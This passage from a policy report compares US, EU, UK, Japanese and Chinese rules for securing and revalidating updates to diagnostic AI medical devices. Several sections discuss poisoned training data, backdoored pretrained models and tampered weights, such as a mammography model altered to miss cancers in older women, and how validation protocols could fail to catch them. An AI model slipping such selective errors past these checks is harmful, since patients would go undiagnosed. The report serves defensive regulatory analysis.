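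- a statement of whether the device currently has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- a description of any vulnerabilities with uncontrolled risk that it has fixed since the last authorization, and how it fixed them;
- an SBOM.

None of this would expose altered weights. The SBOM would list the same components as before, and the manufacturer could truthfully report no critical vulnerabilities, because a weights file that already gives wrong answers isn't a flaw that someone could later exploit. In its 2024 draft, the FDA asked for slightly more, a summary showing reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. Hogan Lovells reports that this left companies unsure how much to write, and the FDA dropped it from the final version.

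The passage affects only the cybersecurity part of a submission, so the manufacturer still has to show that the retrained model works. The FDA also intends to consider known cybersecurity concerns for any type of change.

The guidance's advice on integrity covers model weights. The FDA recommends authenticating "information", which it defines to include the software itself as well as input and output data. It also recommends protecting any data the device needs to be safe and effective, which includes weights because a diagnostic model can't work without them. A manufacturer that follows the guidance will therefore sign every new weights file, even if it classifies the retraining as unlikely to affect cybersecurity.

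The weak point is what happens before an update is signed. The FDA wants the manufacturer's threat model, its analysis of possible attacks, to cover the supply chain, but the shorter paperwork doesn't include an updated threat model. It would make more sense for the paperwork required to depend on where the new weights came from. A manufacturer that switches to another company's pretrained model, or adds scans from a new hospital, has changed its supply chain even if the software's structure is identical.

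### Validating a retrained model

Manufacturers must also follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for how device manufacturers run their operations. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA republished its cybersecurity guidance two days after the regulation took effect, mainly to replace references to the old regulation.

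Under ISO 13485, a manufacturer must validate its finished product, including any software it runs on, by showing that the product can do what it is intended to do. The manufacturer must also review design changes before introducing them and validate them where appropriate. New weights can change every answer a diagnostic product gives, so the manufacturer needs to validate them even if the code is the same.

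The regulation doesn't specify how many cancers a test must include, which groups of patients the manufacturer must check or how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. The tampered mammography update could therefore pass a validation that complies with the law.

The FDA enforces the quality regulation mainly through inspections. It doesn't assess compliance when deciding whether a 510(k) device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If a retrained model needs no new submission, an inspector may not look at its test results until long after hospitals have installed it, if at all.

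### When a changed model needs a new submission

Nearly all AI devices went through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer of such a device must file a new 510(k) for any major change to the intended use and for any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer itself decides whether a change requires a submission. If it concludes that none is necessary, it keeps a record of its reasons in its own files.

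In guidance from 2017, the FDA advises that a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity doesn't need a new 510(k), and neither does one that only returns the device to its authorized specifications. A change does need one if it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. The table applies these rules to the invented head-scan product.

| Change | New submission? | Cybersecurity paperwork for the FDA |
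| --- | --- | --- |
| A patch for Log4j that affects nothing else | Usually not | None |
| Retrained weights that catch more small bleeds | Probably | Probably the shorter set |
| The same retraining under an authorized PCCP | No | None for each version |
| Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 | Almost certainly | Probably the shorter set |
| A new way of delivering and checking updates | Possibly | The full set, if a submission is necessary |

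"Significantly" leaves room for judgment. A manufacturer might decide not to report an update that raises sensitivity from 90% to 91% through retraining, because the change is too small. That would be reasonable for one update, but after five such updates the product could differ considerably from the version the FDA reviewed. The 2017 guidance therefore advises manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, not just with the previous release.

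### Predetermined change control plans

A PCCP lets a manufacturer get authorization for future changes in advance. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorized them. A plan has three parts, shown here for the head-scan product:

1. **Planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the weights on images from new types of CT scanner and may move the threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. The product will still look only for bleeding.
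2. **Test protocol.** Each new version must find at least 348 of 400 bleeds (87%) on scans that the manufacturer has never used for training. Twenty of these scans are from women over 80, and it must find at least 15 of those bleeds. The protocol also limits false alarms.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of the changes. For instance, the retrained model might do worse on images from older scanners, so the test set includes those too.

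The plan lets the manufacturer release a version without asking the FDA again only if the version passes. Teaching the model to detect skull fractures as well would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover it.

The details of the protocol determine how much tampering it can catch. A sound model with 90% sensitivity would pass the overall test about 98% of the time. A model with the group error described earlier, which misses six in ten bleeds in women over 80, would pass about two times in three. If the protocol also required finding at least 15 of the 20 bleeds in those women, fewer than one in 500 such models would pass. If the manufacturer leaves out the test for that group, every later version can be released without being tested on it.

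The plan must also cover the update process. According to Mondaq, manufacturers should describe how they will validate each update, manage its cybersecurity risks, inform users and monitor performance afterwards, including what would trigger a rollback. Each new version or model needs its own unique device identifier, which could help a hospital record which one analyzed a scan.

The FDA doesn't see the test results for each version before hospitals install it. Seeing them would give only limited protection against tampering, because even in an ordinary submission the FDA relies on the manufacturer's results and doesn't routinely run the weights file on its own scans.

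### The 2025 draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to retirement, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft addresses the risks of altered models more directly than the cybersecurity guidance, which mentions AI only briefly. It lists threats such as data poisoning, in which attackers deliberately insert false or altered data, and attempts to steal a model or feed it deceptive input. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they protect against such threats.

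The strongest official US advice on poisoned training data for medical devices is in FDA guidance that was probably still a draft in December 2026. Law firms' analyses of the FDA's newer paper on generative AI mention no final version of the guidance. A draft shows what the FDA is thinking, but it has no formal effect, and manufacturers aren't meant to follow it until the agency finalizes it.

### Changes to an outside foundation model

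A PCCP can't fully cover changes that an outside model's developer makes without notice. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers responses to changes in generative AI devices that range from only requiring the manufacturer to document a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorization before the manufacturer introduces it.

The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device manufacturers to cite in their own submissions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that these files could include commitments to give notice of updates. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary system useful. A developer that earns only a tiny share of its revenue from medical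 customers may see little reason to take part.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorization, has proposed rerunning a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to a model. It also advises negotiating with the developer for a fixed version, which offers better protection because patients may already have received answers from a changed model by the time a nightly test detects it. The test would still be useful for checking that the developer has kept to the agreed version.

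The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. Lenz points out that the FDA has made similar suggestions before but has been reluctant to act on them. The trade looks risky for protection against tampering, because monitoring is slow to reveal small, selective errors.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments arrived. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best able to evaluate their tools. That position does not settle which company should be responsible for a bad update when one makes the device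 and another makes the model.

Business groups worry more about excessive rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to scale its requirements to each product's risk and to avoid sharp boundaries between categories. It warns that manufacturers may otherwise design products around the boundaries instead of the risk.

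New rules could take years. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in the paper.

The current quality regulation already helps manufacturers somewhat by requiring them to make sure that suppliers meet their requirements. ISO 13485 also calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will give notice before making a change that could stop its product from meeting those requirements. A manufacturer that rents a foundation model without such an agreement would have trouble explaining to an inspector how it controls that supplier. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, and the FDA can't use it to make a model developer sign such an agreement.

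How many devices this affects depends on the definition of generative AI. MedTech Dive agrees with Mesko that there are none yet, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as an example of an authorized function based on a language model. In UpDoc, the language model handles the conversation but the medical decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may be why others don't count it.

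### Clinical software outside the device rules

Some software that influences treatment isn't legally a device. The Act excludes certain programs that give recommendations to clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the reasons for each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover programs that analyze medical images, so the head-scan and mammography products are devices.

Programs that record and summarize patients' visits may fall outside the rules, according to Innolitics. If so, their makers have no duties under section 524B or the quality regulation. If a malicious update made such a program leave penicillin allergies out of its notes, doctors who relied on the notes could seriously harm patients, yet the vendor would have no duty to report the problem to the FDA. Health privacy law requires hospitals and many of their vendors to protect the integrity of electronic patient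 records, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model's summaries are correct.

Generative AI makes the boundary harder to draw. Arnold & Porter gives the example of a chat program that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation goes on. A new prompt could have the same effect, so an update might arguably turn an unregulated program into a device. The Chamber wants the FDA to clarify that using generative AI doesn't by itself make a program a device.

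### Reporting corrections and injuries

The U.S. Code requires manufacturers to report some corrections and removals that they start voluntarily. Under FDA regulations, a manufacturer has 10 working days to report one that it began in order to reduce a risk to health. Replacing a faulty weights file remotely can count as a correction. The FDA may then classify the replacement as a recall, even though hospitals keep the product and receive a new version.

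Manufacturers don't have to report routine security patches if the risk to patients is already under control. For a more serious vulnerability, under 2016 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the reporting rule if the manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to it, tells customers within 30 days, fixes the problem within 60 days and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. This exception gives companies a reason to act quickly on a newly discovered flaw, but it would not cover a manufacturer that knew its altered model had already led to serious injuries.

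Manufacturers must also report when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

These duties begin only when someone suspects the device. In the mammography example, no single hospital would see enough extra misses to become suspicious, so the manufacturer would have no cluster of complaints to investigate.

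The device rules also contain no general duty to report a break-in. Suppose a manufacturer finds that somebody used a stolen password to enter its build system, but concludes that no released product was altered. The vulnerability plan under section 524B has to cover disclosure of weaknesses in the product, and a stolen password may not involve one. Hospitals might never hear of the intrusion and so couldn't check the manufacturer's conclusion. This is the main reason for the contract to require notice of a suspected compromise.

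### The Illumina settlement

The US government can also act against a manufacturer that misleads it about security. In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, whose gene sequencers the FDA had warned about in 2022, would pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. This law penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money.

The government alleged that Illumina sold sequencers with security weaknesses to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. It said the company lacked an adequate security program and falsely claimed that its software met cybersecurity standards. The settlement resolved these allegations without a finding that Illumina was liable. The case began with a lawsuit by a former Illumina manager, who received $1.9 million of the settlement.

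The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a sequencer. A company that tells a federal hospital that it signs and validates every model update, knowing that it doesn't, could face a similar case before any patient is harmed. The risk of such a case may do more than an FDA inspection to make manufacturers check what they promise, because an employee who knows the promise is false has a financial reason to report it.

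## What European and other rules require of updates

A manufacturer that sells the same product in Europe must also follow European rules. These are less detailed than the FDA's guidance on protecting updates, but from 2028 they will require manufacturers to guard against poisoned training data and pretrained models, which no US law mentions by name.

The main law is the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. A notified body, a private organization that a government has authorized to certify devices, assesses most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. Europe has no equivalent of the FDA that reviews each application.

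### Software security under the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR sets requirements for all devices. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, considering its life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation. Section 17.4 requires them to specify the minimum hardware, network and security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorized access. For example, the maker of the head-scan product might specify that the product should connect only to the image archive and the update server.

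These sections are binding but general. They don't mention signatures, model weights or training data. The phrase "state of the art" makes them stricter over time, because a manufacturer can't defend unsigned updates by pointing out that they were common in 2010. But the phrase leaves the manufacturer and the notified body to work out the current standard.

MDCG 2019-16, guidance from a group of national device authorities, lists eight security practices taken from a standard for industrial equipment. One is managing security updates, which in that standard includes letting customers verify that a patch is authentic. The guidance also describes security as a responsibility shared between the manufacturer, which designs a secure product and supplies patches, and the hospital, which protects its network, controls access and installs the patches. The guidance isn't binding, but notified bodies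 use it when they assess products. It was written for conventional software, so manufacturers have to decide how to apply it to model weights.

### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

The MDR puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. All three classes require a notified body. In class III, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval before making a change that could affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether to add the change to the existing certificate or carry out a new assessment.

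In classes IIa and IIb, the detailed requirements for updates depend largely on the notified body's procedures and its contract with the manufacturer. The notified body examines the technical files of only a sample of the manufacturer's products. A retrained model in class IIa might therefore reach hospitals before anyone outside the company has looked at its test results, much as in the United States.

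Stricter rules apply to products still sold under certificates from before the MDR. They can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if their design doesn't change significantly. Official guidance counts a change to the algorithm as significant, but not a security patch. Like the US rules for older devices, these rules give manufacturers a reason to put off improving a model.

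A manufacturer that expects a slow review may also combine many improvements in one large update, which makes tampering harder to spot. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new EU rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines, which respond to complaints about inconsistent costs and unclear waiting times. The rules don't cover contracts signed before February 25, 2027, and notified bodies doubt that they have the staff to comply.

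### Data poisoning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, and therefore nearly all diagnostic AI. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, the manipulation of pretrained components used in training.

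Article 15 therefore covers tampering that a signature can't reveal. The head-scan manufacturer would have to show how it protects its labels and checks the foundation model it downloads. But the article doesn't specify how much checking is enough, and no detector can yet reliably show that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

The European technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A manufacturer that starts preparing now has to guess what protection against poisoning a notified body will accept as adequate.

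The AI Act's documentation rules cover more of the supply chain than a US SBOM does. The manufacturer's technical file must describe where the training data came from, how people labeled it and which pretrained systems from other companies went into the product. Regulators could use these files to trace affected products after an attack on a supplier, but hospitals have no general right to see them.

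The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. A manufacturer can avoid reassessment by describing future changes in its original application, much as it would in a US PCCP.

### When Article 15 applies to medical devices

Article 15 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The AI Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed it to August 2, 2028. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

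A separate proposal from December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would revise EU device law and amend the AI Act. It could still change which parts of the Act apply to devices. The table shows the status of each measure in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on medical AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Adopted | Article 15 applies from August 2, 2028 |
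| Commission rules to limit duplicate duties | Required by August 2, 2027 | Could limit Article 15 where device law protects patients at least as well |
| Revision of device law | Proposed | Would take devices out of most of the AI Act |

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to those covered by Section B. The omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The December proposal would move medical devices to Section B too.

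The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded in May that this move "will therefore not be implemented", because Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had rejected it in the omnibus. That conclusion was premature, because device law is being revised in a separate bill. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) predicts that this bill will be the main forum for settling how the two laws overlap. MedTech Europe, an industry association that wants a single set of rules, calls the bill the "critical vehicle" for its concerns.

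Parliament's health committee has approved revisions to the MDR and IVDR that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. MedTech Europe reports that the Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules during the omnibus talks, so manufacturers would be unwise to count on an exemption.

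If devices moved to Section B, protection against poisoning would depend on what replaced Article 15. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, assumes in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that lawmakers would have copied the AI Act's requirements into the MDR. Gleiss Lutz describes a weaker arrangement, in which the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when it adopted further rules under the MDR. Until it adopted those rules, no EU device rule would mention data poisoning. For machinery, the omnibus avoided such a gap by requiring the replacement rules to apply by August 2, 2028.

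#### Products already on sale

Even if nothing else changes, Article 15 won't cover every product in August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include products for some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

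The omnibus doesn't specify whether new weights count as a significant design change. Replacing the foundation model almost certainly would, as would retraining that noticeably alters performance. Manufacturers have an incentive to argue that smaller changes leave the design the same, and an attacker's altered weights could reach hospitals in one of these smaller updates.

Notified bodies that certify medical devices must also apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the omnibus takes effect. This deadline falls about six months before Article 15 applies. Team-NB expects that its members will check the AI requirements as part of the normal device assessment, but warns that they may need entirely new designations to do so.

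### Duties of manufacturers, suppliers and hospitals

Under the MDR, the manufacturer is responsible for the product and its updates, even when a supplier caused the fault. A hospital that modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Changing the head-scan threshold within the range the manufacturer allows should not transfer those duties, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 might if 0.75 is outside that range.

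The AI Act will give manufacturers more influence over suppliers. Under the omnibus's wording, a company that supplies an AI model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. The omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The Act doesn't specifically require the agreement to include notice of model changes, but a manufacturer could hardly meet its own duties without that notice. Free open-source tools are exempt, so the rule wouldn't cover PyTorch, but it does cover open-source general-purpose models. The FDA has no comparable power over a foundation model developer.

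The AI Act also gives hospitals duties. They must follow the system's instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend use and tell the manufacturer. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, a minimum that is too short to trace all the victims of the mammography attack.

#### Break-ins and the NIS2 Directive

The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations, including larger hospitals and device manufacturers, to manage security risks from their suppliers and to consider how securely those suppliers develop software. A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI without asking how the vendor protects its build system could therefore be neglecting its legal duty.

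Organisations covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. An incident can be significant if it could cause other people considerable damage. If an intruder replaced a model's weights, the incident would probably meet this test even before anyone had identified an injured patient. US device law imposes no general duty to report a break-in.

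The NIS2 directive has two important gaps. It usually exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual revenue, including many medical AI start-ups. Manufacturers it does cover must report incidents to the national authorities, but they have to tell their customers only in some circumstances. Each country applies NIS2 through its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one.

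The MDR has separate reporting rules for harm to patients. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. Indirect harm can qualify, such as a cancer that went untreated because the AI missed it. EU rules only encourage hospitals to report, although some countries require it.

### Why the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices

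The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products with software sold in the EU. Its main requirements apply from December 2027. It excludes medical devices because lawmakers thought the MDR already covered their security through risk management, security measures and notified bodies. They also pointed to existing guidance on medical device cybersecurity.

The exclusion avoids duplicate assessments, but the MDR lacks some of the Act's most useful provisions. The Act requires manufacturers to list at least the main software components. They must also deliver security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, which would suit the head-scan product well, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

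Under the omnibus, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will count as meeting those of Article 15. Device manufacturers can't use this rule because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover their products.

### IEC 81001-5-1 and Japan

IEC 81001-5-1 is an international standard for developing and maintaining secure health software, whether or not the software is legally a device. It requires manufacturers to identify components from other suppliers and manage the risks they bring. It divides components into three groups, according to how much responsibility the manufacturer takes:

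- **Maintained software:** the manufacturer takes on the security risk and supplies the fixes.
- **Supported software:** the manufacturer tells customers about known risks and available fixes, but somebody else supplies them.
- **Required software:** the manufacturer considers the risks known before release, and the customer handles later ones.

For updates, the standard requires manufacturers to protect their private keys, give customers a way to verify that files are intact, and secure the computers used to develop the software. These provisions would have been relevant to the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks. However, the standard treats a product as conventional software and contains no method for checking training labels or finding a backdoor in a model's weights.

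A standard is binding only where a law or regulator requires it. IEC 81001-5-1 is voluntary in the EU, but notified bodies commonly treat it as the state of the art, so a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to justify another approach.

Japan comes closest to making IEC 81001-5-1 mandatory. In 2023 its health ministry added cybersecurity to the basic requirements for medical devices, with a transition period that ended on March 31, 2024. The standard isn't named in the requirement, but the ministry has issued notices directing manufacturers to use the Japanese version, JIS T 81001-5-1, to demonstrate compliance. In practice, manufacturers of connected devices therefore need to follow it.

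### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and still follow the EU directives that the MDR replaced. They require manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art but don't mention information security. Great Britain also accepts devices certified under EU rules, so many products there meet the MDR anyway. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

The British regulator, the MHRA, has been working on new rules for software and AI since 2021. In 2023 it published principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. These steps indicate the direction of its policy but don't bind manufacturers. The binding change so far covers products already on sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents in Great Britain within 15 days, as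 in the EU.

The most relevant British advice on model updates is the government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), rather than anything from the MHRA. It recommends that developers publish hashes of model components so that others can verify them. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat their security tests, and that the organisation running the system tell users before it updates a model. The code suggests preview access and fixed versions so that customers can evaluate a change first. A hospital could copy several of these provisions into its contract.

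In England, mandatory NHS safety standards also require manufacturers of health IT systems to keep a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Manufacturers must revise it when a change affects safety and make it available to the hospital.

### China's test for retrained models

China's device regulator has unusually specific guidance on AI updates. Under its 2022 review principles, a change to the algorithm itself is a major update, and the manufacturer must apply to change the device's registration. If the manufacturer has only retrained the model on more data, it compares the new version with the registered one on the same test set. A statistically significant difference in performance makes the update major.

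As in the FDA's 2017 advice, the comparison is with the last version the regulator accepted, not the previous update. But the result depends on the size of the test set. In the mammography example, the tampered model would find about 263 of 300 cancers instead of 270. If retraining had also changed other answers, that difference probably wouldn't be statistically significant, and the update would count as minor.

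### US, EU and UK rules compared

"Guidance" in the table includes voluntary standards. "Neither" means that no general law or guidance answers the question directly.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must manufacturers sign updates? | **Guidance:** the FDA recommends it; section 524B requires only reasonable security | **Guidance:** customers should be able to verify updates; the MDR requires state-of-the-art security | **Guidance:** the AI security code recommends publishing hashes |
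| Must they revalidate changed weights? | **Law,** but with no minimum test size | **Law,** but with no minimum test size | **Law,** but with no minimum test size |
| Must they list components? | **Law** for software in cyber devices; training data not covered | **Guidance** now; **law** from August 2028 for describing training data and pretrained models | **Guidance** |
| Must they tell hospitals about a model change? | **Guidance** for changes under a PCCP | **Neither** for routine changes; **law** for safety corrections | **Guidance** generally; **law** in England if the change affects the safety case |
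| Must they report tampering? | **Law** if it may have caused, or could cause, death or serious injury | **Law** for serious incidents; NIS2 also covers significant break-ins at larger organisations | **Law** for serious incidents |
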